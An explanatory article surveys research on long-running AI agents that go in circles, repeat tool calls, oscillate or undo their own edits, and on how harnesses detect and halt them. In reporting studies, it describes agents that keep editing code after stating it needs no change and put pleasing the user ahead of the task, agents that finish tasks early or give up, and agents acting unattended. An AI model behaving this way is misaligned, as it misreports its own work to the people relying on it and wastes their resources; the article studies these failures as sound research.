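# Detecting when long-running AI agents go in circles or undo their own work, and deciding when to halt them

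## How a long-running agent works and what counts as going in circles

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, executing it with a tool and reading the result. The tool may be a command line, a file editor, a web browser or a simulated mouse. Such agents fix bugs, operate desktop programs and build whole applications, sometimes over hundreds of steps with nobody watching. Some keep working long after they have stopped making progress. They repeat a command that has already failed, or restore code they removed ten minutes earlier. Whoever runs the agent has to notice this and decide whether to end the attempt, which is hard because agents that eventually succeed often do the same things.

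### The cycle of action and observation

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle as it runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt that contains instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the entire extended prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a message instead of a tool call, so a message that the work is done ends the cycle whether or not the work is any good.

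The harness is the software around the model. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish the agent, which picks the next action, from the harness, which runs the control loop, executes the tools, manages memory and handles retries. They find that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can complete. One attempt at a task is a run, and the ordered record of its actions and observations is its trajectory. Most harnesses also limit each run. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists maximum turns, timeouts, retry limits, budgets and recursion limits as examples, and warns that without an effective limit a cycle can continue indefinitely.

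The prompt contains the model's only record of its earlier steps, and its maximum length is called the context window. Hundreds of tool calls can fill it. When the history passes a set size, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues from there, a process called context compression or compaction. A March 2026 Anthropic account of its harnesses for runs of several hours contrasts compaction with a reset, in which a new agent starts with an empty context window and a written handoff from the previous agent. Anthropic needed resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it tended to wrap up work too early as it neared what it took to be its limit. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, so Anthropic dropped the resets.

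Compression can lead an agent to go in circles because the summary may leave out the line recording that an approach failed. Without that line in its prompt, the agent may try the approach again.

### Five ways of getting nowhere

Suppose a program has a function that reads dates such as 03/04/2026 with the day first. Test A gives it that date from an American customer and expects March 4. Test B gives it the same date from a British customer and expects April 3. Test A fails, and a user asks an agent to fix the failure without breaking anything else.

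The agent changes the function to read the month first. Test A passes and test B breaks. The agent switches the function back to day first, so B passes and A breaks, and then it switches again. Every edit is a sensible response to the latest error message. A function that checks the customer's country before reading the date would pass both tests, but the agent won't find it by switching between the two orders.

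The first half of this cycle is easy to find in real trajectories. *ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents fix several bugs in the same codebase in sequence, describes a patch that fixed its target bug but broke a test that had been passing. This may be an ordinary setback or the start of a cycle, depending on what the agent does next.

The date example is an **oscillation**, movement back and forth between the same states without settling. It is also a case of **self-undoing**, since each edit after the first removes the agent's own work. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. An agent that writes a cache for the date function and deletes it forty steps later has undone its work once, without oscillating. An agent can also oscillate without destroying anything of value, as an example in *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows. An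 agent in a text simulation of household chores had to put a cool tomato in the microwave, but it put one in without cooling it. It then examined the microwave, opened it, saw the tomato, closed the door and examined the microwave again. Without help, it was still repeating these actions when it reached the limit of 100 steps. In another version, a stronger model took over for two actions, opening the door and taking the tomato out, and the original agent finished the task at step 34.

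A **loop** is simpler. The agent repeats an earlier action and gets the same observation back. In the date example, the agent would be in a loop if it ran test A, saw it fail, and ran it again without changing the code. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which an agent was counting clusters of online servers on a grid. It had one tool to find an unvisited server and another to mark a server as visited. It ran the same search three times without marking anything, and got the same coordinates each time. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes a less obvious kind of loop, in which the agent rereads the same material without ever making an edit.

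Loops, oscillation and self-undoing make up thrashing, which is sustained activity with no net progress. Two other failures also result in no net progress, but in a different way.

The first is **goal drift**, in which the agent's actions move further and further from the goal it was given. For example, an agent sets out to fix test A, finds that the project uses an old date library, and starts replacing the library everywhere. Sixty steps later it is updating the documentation, and test A still fails. The agent hasn't repeated anything, and each step may be competent. It has lost what Chen, Wang and Qu call coherence, because its actions no longer follow from a single, consistent picture of the goal.

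The other is a **stall without repetition**. The agent tries a stricter text pattern for the date, then a different parsing library, then the rule that any number above 12 must be a day, which can't resolve 03/04. Each action is new and each error message may be too, so a monitor that looks for repeats will find none. Changing approach is also poor evidence that the agent is recovering. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) searched an agent's written reasoning on 361 desktop tasks for phrases such as "different approach" and "not working". Failed runs contained an average of 25.6 such phrases, compared with 3.5 in successful runs. Failed runs were also 2.4 times as long, which accounts for part of the gap.

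### Sound behavior that looks the same

An agent that starts a twenty-minute build and checks once a minute whether it has finished will get nineteen identical "still running" replies. Waiting is the right thing to do here, even though the repetition looks like a loop, because the build advances between checks. If the build has crashed and its status will never change, the same behavior is a real loop. *CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer screen, handles this ambiguity in two stages. Fixed rules first flag suspicious patterns, including repeated waiting or scrolling. A language model then judges separately whether the next action would continue a loop without progress. The system withholds the rules' evidence from the model to avoid biasing its judgment.

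Rerunning a test after an edit is sound for a different reason. Even if the test fails in the same way, the code has changed, so the result shows that this edit was not the fix. Yu and colleagues therefore count an action as repeated only when the agent takes it in the same observed state.

*TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) profiled Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 60 bug-fixing tasks from real Python projects. In 45 of the runs, the agent hit the same error more than once. Of those runs, 36 still succeeded, compared with 14 of the 15 runs without a repeated error. Failure was somewhat more likely in runs with a repeated error, but a rule that ended every run at its first repeated error would have stopped 36 successful runs to catch nine failures. The measure of repetition is crude. It compares only the first line of each error, with numbers and file paths removed,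 and ignores any edits in between, so it counts a great deal of ordinary debugging as repetition. The results are a good reason to be wary of simple rules, but they are less informative about rules that also track the state of the code.

Reverting a failed experiment is sound practice, even though it resembles self-undoing. Suppose an agent swaps in a new date library, sees six tests fail and restores the old code. The files are back where they began, but the trajectory now records that the new library does not work here. In one of its harnesses, Anthropic deliberately made the agent choose, after each round of feedback on a web design, between refining the current direction and dropping it for another. On the tenth round of work on a museum website, the agent scrapped a polished page and rebuilt the site as a three-dimensional gallery. The engineer in charge considered this a creative leap,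 though a count of deleted lines would have made it look like the worst step of the run.

A productive step brings in new information, moves the work closer to the goal, or both. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) builds on the second criterion, defining an action loop as the repeated choice of a few actions that neither improve the state of the task nor bring the agent nearer to completing it.

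In the date example, the two criteria identify the third edit as the first wasted step, because its result is already on record. The first edit is fine because it reveals that test B depends on the order of day and month. Switching back is also defensible because it restores a known state. By then, the trajectory contains enough information to work out that neither order can satisfy both tests. The number of passing tests stays at one out of two throughout. A harness that flags the first reversal is therefore too strict, but flagging only the tenth would let most of the waste happen.

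However, neither criterion is easy to apply. An agent that has drifted, or that has stalled without repeating itself, still receives new observations at every step. These count only if they bear on the goal, which takes judgment to decide. They also have to remain in the prompt. If context compression drops the record that reading the month first broke test B, the third edit is a reasonable first attempt given what the prompt still contains.

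People usually can't see how far an agent is from its goal, so they count something else, such as passing tests. That number can fall even as the agent makes progress. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of agents repairing bugs that span several places in a codebase, describes partial fixes to a group of related files that caused two new test failures. The failures corresponded to a third file, which the agents had not changed. The study recommends treating such failures as a sign of missing edits and following the dependencies. An agent that reacted by reverting its patch would have undone correct work. A newly failing test can mean that a change should be reverted or that it is incomplete, and the test report alone often doesn't show which.

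### Stopping too early and stopping too late

Because the evidence is ambiguous, any rule for halting an agent will sometimes stop a run that would have succeeded (a false abort) and sometimes let a hopeless run continue.

Stopping an agent late wastes money, but the harm it does in the meantime may matter more. In the profile by Li and colleagues, the ten failed runs made up 17% of the tasks and 32% of the spending. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) describes an unattended agent that circles a problem until its budget is gone or, worse, takes several consequential actions before anyone notices. An agent that keeps changing a date function and changing it back in a private copy of the code wastes tokens, the units of text by which providers bill. If it does this on a live booking system, it also changes customers' reservations each time.

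A false abort costs the lost success and everything already spent on it, and it may leave the code halfway through a change. It is also hard to see. A run that someone has stopped never shows what it would have done, so the only way to count false aborts is to let runs finish and then work out where the rule would have cut them off. Kumar and colleagues did this for their 361 desktop tasks, using an alarm that combines several signs of trouble, and tried it at different levels of sensitivity:

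| Target share of successful runs stopped by mistake | Output tokens saved | Tasks fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (no stopping) | 0% | 80.3% |
| 2% | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| 5% | 23.1% | 76.2% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 72.3% |
| 20% | 36.9% | 64.3% |

Later token savings sacrifice many more solved tasks than the first ones. The most cautious setting saves 17.7% of the tokens and reduces solved tasks by 1.6 points. Moving from the 10% setting to the 20% setting saves another 8.6% but lowers solved tasks by a further 8 points, a poor trade for almost anyone who wants the tasks done. These figures describe one system and may overstate its performance, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same runs that they then scored. Still, the trade-off favors a cautious alarm wherever the only possible response is to kill the run.

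A simple limit on the number of steps has the same problem. Among the Python projects that Li and colleagues profiled, failed runs averaged 45 turns and successful runs 20 on Matplotlib, compared with 36 and 31 on Sphinx. A limit of 40 turns would stop the typical failed run on Matplotlib but not on Sphinx, while a limit of 30 would cut off the typical successful Sphinx run just before it finished. Their controller learns a separate turn budget for each project and checks a run more closely when it exceeds that budget. If a language model then judges the agent to be stuck, the controller first tells the agent to try something else. It normally ends the run only if the same pattern returns and the model again judges the agent to be stuck.

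## Repeated actions and lost history

The simplest way for an agent to go in circles is to repeat a call that has already returned its answer. A program can count these repeats without knowing anything about the task, so researchers can test what causes them and what stops them.

### Two ways to count

DeLoop, the October 2026 study that described the server-counting agent, defines repeats strictly. Chen and colleagues put each tool call into a canonical form, so that spacing and argument order make no difference. Step t is a repeat if its canonical call aₜ and observation oₜ exactly match those of any earlier step in the run, that is, if (aₜ, oₜ) = (aᵢ, oᵢ) for some i < t. A run with at least one repeat is a looping run, and the loop rate is the percentage of runs that loop.

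The rule ignores what happened between the two calls, so it also counts reasonable repetition, such as rerunning a test after an edit and finding that it still fails, or checking on a slow build.

*TIDE* (2026), a framework for diagnosing agents from their trajectories, uses the state of the environment instead. It defines a cycle as a stretch of actions that ends in the state where it began and contains no smaller cycle. An action that changes nothing is a cycle of length one. A loop is a cycle that directly follows an identical cycle, so the first pass is not counted as a loop. The loop ratio is the number of actions inside loops divided by the total number of actions.

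Suppose an agent in a grid puzzle takes ten actions. It moves up into a wall three times and stays where it is. It steps right and back left, tries the wall once more, and then reaches the goal in four moves across new squares. The second and third attempts at the wall directly repeat the first, so they count as loops. The step right and back is a new cycle, so it doesn't count. The last attempt at the wall repeats an old cycle but doesn't directly follow it, so it doesn't count either. The loop ratio is 2/10, or 20%. Under DeLoop's rule, the last attempt also counts, for a total of three repeats. In the loop rate, though, this run counts the same as a run with one repeat or thirty.

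### What compression adds

Chen and colleagues ran most of their experiments on CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. Their main agent was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. With its full history in the prompt, it looped in 29.0% of runs. They then had the harness summarize the history whenever it passed 4,096 tokens, keeping only the instructions, the task and the six latest messages word for word. The loop rate rose to 57.3%, and the share of tasks solved fell from 31.7% to 25.1%. Lowering the threshold to 2,048 tokens raised the loop rate to 64.7%.

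To test whether missing records caused the repeats, they took 300 compressed histories, each ending just before the agent's next action. One version of each history kept the latest completed call and its result, while the other left them out. The agent repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Only the record differed, so its absence caused the extra repeats. Real summaries remove less than this test did, since they usually keep some trace of what the agent did. In a related test at points where the agent had looped, a one-line note saying the agent had already run the call prevented repeats almost as well as the original record. The agent repeated the call in 17.6% of samples with the note, 15.3% with the original record and 43.3% with neither.

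Lost records explain only part of the looping. In 25.2% of compressed runs, the agent repeated a call that still appeared word for word in its prompt, close to the 29.0% for agents with their full history. In another 32.1% of compressed runs, summaries had replaced every call that the agent repeated. Compression therefore seems to add a second source of repeats to one that exists even with full history. Not every model loops more with summaries, though. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 44.0% of runs with its full history and 43.7% with summaries.

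Some of the added repeats are also reasonable. If a summary has dropped a file's contents, rereading the file restores information the agent needs. DeLoop's rule counts this as a loop because it compares each step with the whole trajectory, including parts the agent can no longer see. In *CliffCompaction* (2026), a coding agent running Kimi K2.7 needed more steps per task under every compression method, and almost all the extra steps went into rereading files. With its full history, the agent reread files 10.9 times per task. Summaries added 2.4 rereads per task, and methods that dropped old tool outputs added 3.8 to 5.0.

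The harm from compression is uneven. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) examined nine coding sessions, in which 24 of 61 rereads fetched content that the agent had read before a compression. Three sessions accounted for 21 of those 24, while four sessions had no rereads at all, even though compression occurred in every session. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found a similar pattern with two newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3. Most compressions added a little work, and a few caused the severe damage.

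*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of single compressions with MiniMax-M3. The agent worked in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that it controls through code. At 590 compression points, the researchers restored the same app state and let the agent continue for up to five actions, with either the raw recent history or the summary. With the summary, it made 0.108 more failed calls on the first action. Repeats of earlier calls rose by only 0.031 on the first action, but rose more from the second action on. The agent could look up anything it had lost, because the apps still held the data. Min and colleagues argue that the summary weakened the agent's grasp of where it stood in the task.

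Agents also repeat calls that are still visible in their history. A record of an earlier call does less to prevent a repeat as the history grows. When Qwen3-8B eventually looped, it repeated the call in 4.9% of samples taken right after the call had run, compared with 16.5% of samples taken at the later point where it looped. *TIDE* links loops to overconfidence, because models spread their probability over fewer actions at looping steps than at other steps.

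*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) suggests that unchanged feedback also keeps a loop going. Zenkri and Brock gave GPT-4o a simulated mechanical puzzle whose parts block one another in a hidden order, and randomly falsified the reported outcomes of some actions. With truthful reports, GPT-4o solved 23.3% of trials. When 40% of the reports were false, it solved about 2.85 times as many, and the share of trials with repeated action sequences fell by about a quarter from roughly 80%. A failed push leaves the puzzle unchanged, so a truthful report gives the model nearly the same input as before, while a false one may prompt it to try something else. Zenkri and Brock treat this as only a plausible mechanism, because GPT-4o is an old model and each noise level had only 30 trials.

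### Loops in stronger models

*TIDE* reports loop ratios for 17 models in five text environments, with the full history available. The tasks are online shopping (WebShop), household chores (AlfWorld), sudoku, crossing a grid with holes (FrozenLake) and stacking blocks (BlocksWorld). These eight models cover most of the range, with the loop ratio in percent:

| Model | WebShop | AlfWorld | Sudoku | FrozenLake | BlocksWorld |
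|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 17.5 | 10.4 | 15.7 | 63.3 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.7 | 0.3 | 22.5 | 32.0 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 5.7 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 37.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1 | 0.9 | 14.7 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.6 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9.2 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

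The strongest models hardly loop, and larger models usually loop less than smaller ones of the same family. On FrozenLake, however, the larger Qwen3 and Llama models both looped more than the smaller ones and also solved more tasks. *TIDE* calls a low loop ratio necessary but not sufficient for efficient progress. It is clearly not sufficient, because Llama-3.1-8B looped in only 5.4% of its actions on FrozenLake and solved 12% of the tasks. "Necessary" looks too strong as a rule for comparing models, since Qwen3-30B solved 61% even though more than a third of its actions were in loops.

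How often an agent loops also depends on its environment. When *TIDE* analyzed existing logs of agents that operate a computer through its screen, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a loop ratio of 1.4% on the desktop benchmark OSWorld and 21.6% on another, WindowsAgentArena.

DeLoop's figures for Gemini look much worse than *TIDE*'s. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model than the one in the table, looped in 21.3% of CodeGym runs with its full history and 34.3% with summarization on. Most of the gap probably comes from how the two studies count loops. DeLoop's loop rate counts runs with any repeat, while *TIDE*'s loop ratio counts repeated actions. With its full history, Qwen3-8B had a repeat in about 29% of runs, but repeats made up only 6.6% of its actions. If Gemini's repeats are equally sparse, its 21.3% of runs would correspond to about 5% of actions. *TIDE* would also exclude any of those repeats that did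 not directly follow the original. The tasks differ too, so the two studies' figures don't contradict each other but can't be used interchangeably.

Chen and colleagues' headline comparison also exaggerates the effect of compression on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It compares all the full-history runs with only those summarization runs that grew long enough to be compressed, and finds 2.9 times as many loops in the latter, but long runs loop more even without compression. On the 139 tasks where compression occurred, the model looped in 33.1% of runs without compression and 61.9% with it, 1.9 times as many.

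Compression can set off long loops even in recent models, and even when no information has been lost. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, tested seven models on 1,514 data-analysis tasks. Their compression replaces the history with a short working memory that the agent rewrites after every step. On one benchmark, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs then reached 100 or more model calls, at eight times the cost, while none did without compression. In one task, it recorded the right answer by the ninth call and then "verified" it for about 300 more actions. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 were the two models most prone to answering without looking at the data, and 81% of their repeats rechecked a value still in the working memory. Telling such an agent what it has already found may not help, because it keeps checking even when it has that information.

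### Do loops cause failure?

In CodeGym runs with summarization, Qwen3-8B failed 84.9% of the runs that contained a loop and 67.7% of those that did not. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 47.6% and 11.7%. All six Qwen3 and Gemini models in this comparison failed more often in runs that contained a loop.

Task difficulty may explain at least part of why Gemini's looping runs failed four times as often as its loop-free ones. Hard tasks are more likely to end in failure whether or not the repeats do any harm, and they also make for longer runs, which give the agent more chances to repeat itself. Qwen3-8B's looping runs had about ten more actions than its loop-free ones.

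Another result from the same study suggests that task difficulty is part of the explanation. With the full history, Qwen3-8B's odds of failing were 1.62 times as high on tasks with an exact repeat as on other tasks, and 2.00 times as high on tasks where it repeated a call and got something new. A repeated call that returns new information isn't wasted the way a loop is, so these calls are probably linked to failure because they occur on tasks that require a lot of checking. Yu and colleagues, who counted repeats only from the third execution of an action in the same state, also found high failure rates. In their household simulation, 30 of the 44 tasks with such repeats failed, and on another benchmark, MapReader, 61 of 64 did. Repetition is therefore a useful warning sign, but these counts don't show how many of the tasks would have succeeded without it.

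A better test is to remove the loops and see whether the agent solves more tasks.

### Remedies and what they change

Chen and colleagues tried many remedies on the same 300 CodeGym tasks with Qwen3-8B. Every row below except the first uses compression at 4,096 tokens:

| Setting | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.2 |
| Standard summary | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
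| Summary plus a ledger of tried actions | 62.7% | 23.3% | 15.5 |
| Summary plus a trace of every call | 52.0% | 25.0% | 14.2 |
| ACON, a compressor with tuned instructions | 46.3% | 29.3% | 14.8 |
| Blocker for duplicate calls | 5.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Self-critique when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Reminder when stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| More random choice of actions | 63.3% | 29.3% | 17.0 |
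| DeLoop training | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
| DeLoop training with added data | 10.1% | 30.3% | 5.9 |

Most of the remedies were tested only once per task, so a difference of two or three points in tasks solved could easily be chance.

Summaries that list what the agent has already done helped little here, and the ledger of tried actions did worse than the standard summary. Min and colleagues had more success tuning the instructions for writing summaries. At each of 12 compression points, they generated three candidate summaries and let the agent continue from each one. They counted the failed and repeated calls that followed and kept the best and worst summary at each point. A language model then compared the pairs and rewrote the instructions. On AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 solved 77.1% of tasks with the new instructions, compared with 71.4% under the best existing compression method and 85.7% with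 the full history. It took about as many steps as it did with the full history. The same instructions worked even better for Kimi K2.7 Code, which solved 84.5% of the tasks with them and 82.7% without compression.

The two studies used different models and methods, so it isn't clear why one succeeded and the other mostly failed. MiniMax-M3 and Kimi are far more capable than Qwen3-8B and may make better use of a good summary. It may also matter that Min and colleagues selected summaries by what the agent did next, whereas the ledger is based on a guess about what the agent needs.

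A blocker is more direct. When the agent requests a call it has already made, the harness refuses to run it and returns the earlier result with a warning. This cut the loop rate to 5.7% counting only calls that ran, though the rate was 46.7% when refused calls were included. The agent still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. It had to generate each of these calls before the harness could refuse it, so token use didn't fall. The number of tasks solved barely changed either, which is the clearest evidence that running repeated calls was not what made this agent fail.

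Blocking repeated calls also has a drawback that may not show up in the averages. The harness must decide whether to block a call before the result is available. In unblocked runs, about 30% of the agent's repeated calls returned something new, such as a passing test result after an edit fixed the code. Blocking such a call leaves the agent with an outdated result.

Other remedies act only when a stuck detector, a rule that watches for repetition, raises an alarm. The harness can then have the model critique its own recent work, a method called Reflexion, or send it a reminder. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) gives examples, including a reminder that the agent has just used the same action twice and should read the latest observation carefully before trying it again. In Chen and colleagues' tests, neither self-critique nor a reminder clearly changed how often agents looped, how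 many tasks they solved or how many steps they took. Ending the run at the alarm reduced the share of tasks solved to 21.7%, so some runs that looked stuck would probably have recovered.

In a single run, making the agent choose its actions more randomly produced more loops but also more solved tasks, so more looping doesn't have to mean fewer solved tasks.

### Training on an agent's own loops

DeLoop's own remedy is to fine-tune the model. When an agent loops and later gets out, the trajectory contains both a mistake and a correction. In the server-counting task, the mistake was the repeated search and the correction was marking the server as visited. Chen and colleagues pair each repeated call with the first later action that is neither a repeat nor the same call, and attach both to the history just before the mistake. They then apply direct preference optimization, which trains the model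 to raise the probability of the correction relative to the mistake. Nobody has to label the data or know whether the run succeeded, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs came from failed runs.

Both halves of each training pair help reduce looping. Qwen3-8B's loop rate was 6.1% after training on full pairs, but 37.7% after training only to imitate the corrections. When random actions from the same history replaced the corrections, the rate was 41.9%.

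The steps per task fell from 15.0 to 4.7, but the share of tasks solved hardly changed, partly because the agent had mostly learned to submit a final answer instead of looping. At 250 points where the original agent had looped, training cut repeats from 15.6% to 6.0% of the agent's choices and raised final-answer submissions from 3.6% to 24.0%. It did not make the recorded correction any more common.

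On the 164 tasks that the trained agent answered within four steps on average, both versions solved 30.1% of runs, although the trained agent took only 2.7 steps and the original took 13.0. The trained agent also looped less than the original in runs of similar length, so shorter runs don't explain all of the drop in looping.

With a higher learning rate, however, the same training produced an agent that gave up early. The loop rate fell to 0.7%, but the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and solved 19.3%. Chen and colleagues derive a limit that explains why. If the compressed prompt doesn't show whether an action is new, so that every action has at least a probability δ of being a repeat, an agent that takes W actions on average makes at least δW repeats on average. To keep average repeats at or below ε per task, it can average at most ε/δ actions. For example, if δ is 25% and the target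 is half a repeat per task, the agent can average at most two actions. The only other way to reduce loops is to lower δ, by keeping better records or making better use of them.

Adding pairs from household chores and command-line tasks helped Qwen3-8B solve 30.3% of the CodeGym tasks, close to the 31.7% it solved with its full history. *CARE-PO* (2026) trains agents to avoid more kinds of waste, including new calls that return nothing useful. Before training, a judge model rated 61% of the calls by its 9-billion-parameter agent as removable. Repeated calls accounted for the largest part of the reduction after training.

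Larger models gained more from training on their own loops alone. Qwen3-14B went from 45.1% to 52.3% of tasks solved and Qwen3-32B from 37.7% to 44.8%. Both recovered most of what they had lost to compression. They still worked for eight or nine steps per task, so they had not simply learned to quit. By contrast, Qwen3-8B initially solved only 3.5% of tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. Training with the added data cut its loop rate there from 96.5% to 83.5%, but it then solved only 1.5% of tasks.

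## Agents that undo and redo their own edits

Unlike a repeated search, which leaves the agent's work unchanged, a reversed edit removes some of it. If the agent later writes the same code again, it has done that work twice.

### Ten requests for more refactoring

Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) report the most direct measurements in *Your Wish Is My Commit*. They repeatedly asked coding agents to refactor code that needed little refactoring. Refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does, has no natural end, so the agent has to decide when the code is good enough.

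The study used 60 Java codebases. Fifty were reference solutions to standard algorithm problems, each 13 to 229 lines long, and ten were highly graded student programs of roughly 1,400 to 2,100 lines. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code. In each of the ten turns in a run, another language model played a developer who asked for further refactoring but could not specify what to change, where, why or how. The agent stayed in the same session, so it could see its earlier edits and explanations.

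Jiang and colleagues reasoned that a well-calibrated agent would decline to edit on the first turn, or make one round of improvements and then decline. They call any editing beyond that over-compliance, a form of language models' tendency to put pleasing the user ahead of the task.

### Six signals

Three of the study's signals use line counts. A turn's churn is the number of lines the agent added, deleted or modified, divided by the number of lines in the original codebase. The first signal is the total churn before the first turn without an edit, which counts as the agent's first stop. The second is the total churn after that stop. A stop claim is a statement that the work is finished or needs no further change, and the third signal is the share of turns with a stop claim in which the agent edited the code anyway.

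The other three signals track named code elements, such as classes and methods. Let Nₜ be the set of elements after turn t and N₀ the original set, and let a minus sign between two sets remove the members of the second from the first. Rollback counts elements that the agent added and later deleted:

rollback = Σₜ |(Nₜ₋₁ − Nₜ) − N₀|

Reimplementation counts elements that disappear and come back:

reimplementation = the number of elements n with n ∈ Nᵢ, n ∉ Nⱼ and n ∈ Nₖ for some i < j < k

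Recurrence measures how often the agent returns to code it has already changed. Let Cₜ be the elements it added, deleted or edited in turn t, and Hₜ₋₁ the elements it changed in any earlier turn. Then

ρₜ = |Cₜ ∩ Hₜ₋₁| / |Cₜ|

with ρₜ = 0 for a turn without changes. Recurrence is the average of ρₜ from the second turn to the last.

Suppose an agent receives a 20-line program with a single function, parse, and four requests to refactor it:

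| Turn | What the agent does | Lines changed | Functions afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves part of parse into a new function, clean | 8 | parse, clean |
| 2 | Folds clean back into parse | 8 | parse |
| 3 | Replies that the code is fine and edits nothing | 0 | parse |
| 4 | Replies that the code is fine but brings clean back | 8 | parse, clean |

The first stop is turn 3. Churn is 16/20 = 0.8 before it and 8/20 = 0.4 after it. One of the two stop claims came with an edit, so the third signal is 50%. Rollback is 1 because the agent deleted its own function in turn 2, and reimplementation is 1 because it added that function back in turn 4. Every function that changed in turns 2 and 4 had changed before, so recurrence is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 67%.

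### What the models did

Only 454 of the 3,000 turns, about 15%, ended without an edit. In 378 of those turns the agent refused outright, in 275 it asked for a concrete goal, and in 214 it said the code was already good. Many replies did more than one of these.

The averages for the 50 algorithm programs differ widely between models:

| Model | First turn without an edit | Churn up to that turn | Stop claims that came with an edit | Rollbacks per program |
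|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2 | 9.4 | 24.3% | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 5 | 8.2 | 36.0% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | near 10 | 9.5 | 4.0% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | near 10 | 20.5 | 4.0% | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 31.0 | 16.0% | 13.0 |

A churn of 31 means that GPT-5.4 changed 31 times as many lines as the original program contained. These programs were tiny and grew as the agents worked, so the multiples look large. On the student programs, churn before the first stop ranged from 0.47 for Opus 4.8 to 0.88 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 still changed well over a thousand lines in programs that had earned top marks.

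Opus 4.8 stopped earliest on the algorithm programs but edited most afterward, with a later churn of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.4 for GPT-5.5. Jiang and colleagues conclude that it loses its restraint when the user asks again. The difference is partly because Opus 4.8 had nearly seven turns left after its average first stop, while GPT-5.5 had hardly any. Opus 4.8's churn also dropped after the first stop, from an average of roughly 2.9 per turn to 1.0.

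The stop-claim figures are weaker evidence than they look. On the student programs, Opus 4.8 edited the code in 71.7% of the turns with a stop claim, more than twice the rate of any other model. The researchers found stop claims by searching each turn's reasoning and reply for set phrases. They tuned the search to pick out turns without edits, and it found 430 of those 454 turns, but it also matched about 167 turns in which the agent did edit. The researchers count those 167 turns as search errors when they report a precision of 72%, but as contradictions by the agents in the stop-claim signal. Some may be neither. An agent that makes a small cleanup and then writes that the code needs nothing more is being consistent, but a phrase search can't distinguish this from editing against its own judgment.

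Comparing models on this signal is also risky. GPT-5.4 edited in each of the first nine turns on every algorithm program, so every stop claim it made in those turns came with an edit. Yet its rate is only 16%. This may be because runs without a stop claim counted as zero in the average. If so, the low GPT rates would mostly reflect how rarely those models claimed to be finished.

The signals that track code elements come closer to measuring how often agents undo their own work. GPT-5.4 added an average of 47.9 elements per algorithm program and made 13.0 rollbacks, about one for every four additions. Reimplementation was much rarer. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest average, at 1.32 elements per program, while both Claude models averaged 0.02, or one element each across 50 programs. Recurrence was 23% to 26% for the GPT models, 13% for Sonnet 4.6 and 4% for Opus 4.8, which mostly spread its edits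 over new code.

In their one test of reasoning effort, Jiang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on a binary search program ten times at each of five effort settings. Rollback and reimplementation both increased with effort. At least for this program, then, too little reasoning can't be the only reason the agent reverses itself. The test doesn't explain the increase, but an agent that reasons more may make more edits and so have more to reverse.

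### Thrashing or ordinary revision?

Jiang and colleagues describe their simulated user as semi-adversarial and a worst case. It represents people who direct an agent in plain language without reading the code and can't tell when the work is finished. Most long runs instead start with a definite goal, and nobody prompts the agent again. The finding that 85% of turns ended in an edit therefore doesn't tell us how often agents keep editing after an ordinary task is done. It is more relevant to a harness that automatically tells the agent to continue whenever it stops.

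Agents also kept editing on large open-source projects such as Elasticsearch and Guava, where single turns changed thousands of lines. Churn and rollback both rose when the simulated user gave concrete directions in the style of an experienced developer. That increase is hard to attribute to over-compliance, because the agent was doing what the user had specifically asked for, and successive directions from one user can conflict.

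The code was also less finished than the study's design assumes. Measures of complexity, suspect code patterns and technical debt all improved sharply after the first round of edits and then leveled off, while dependencies between classes kept increasing. These measures don't fully capture readability, and the researchers did not check whether the programs still worked after ten rounds.

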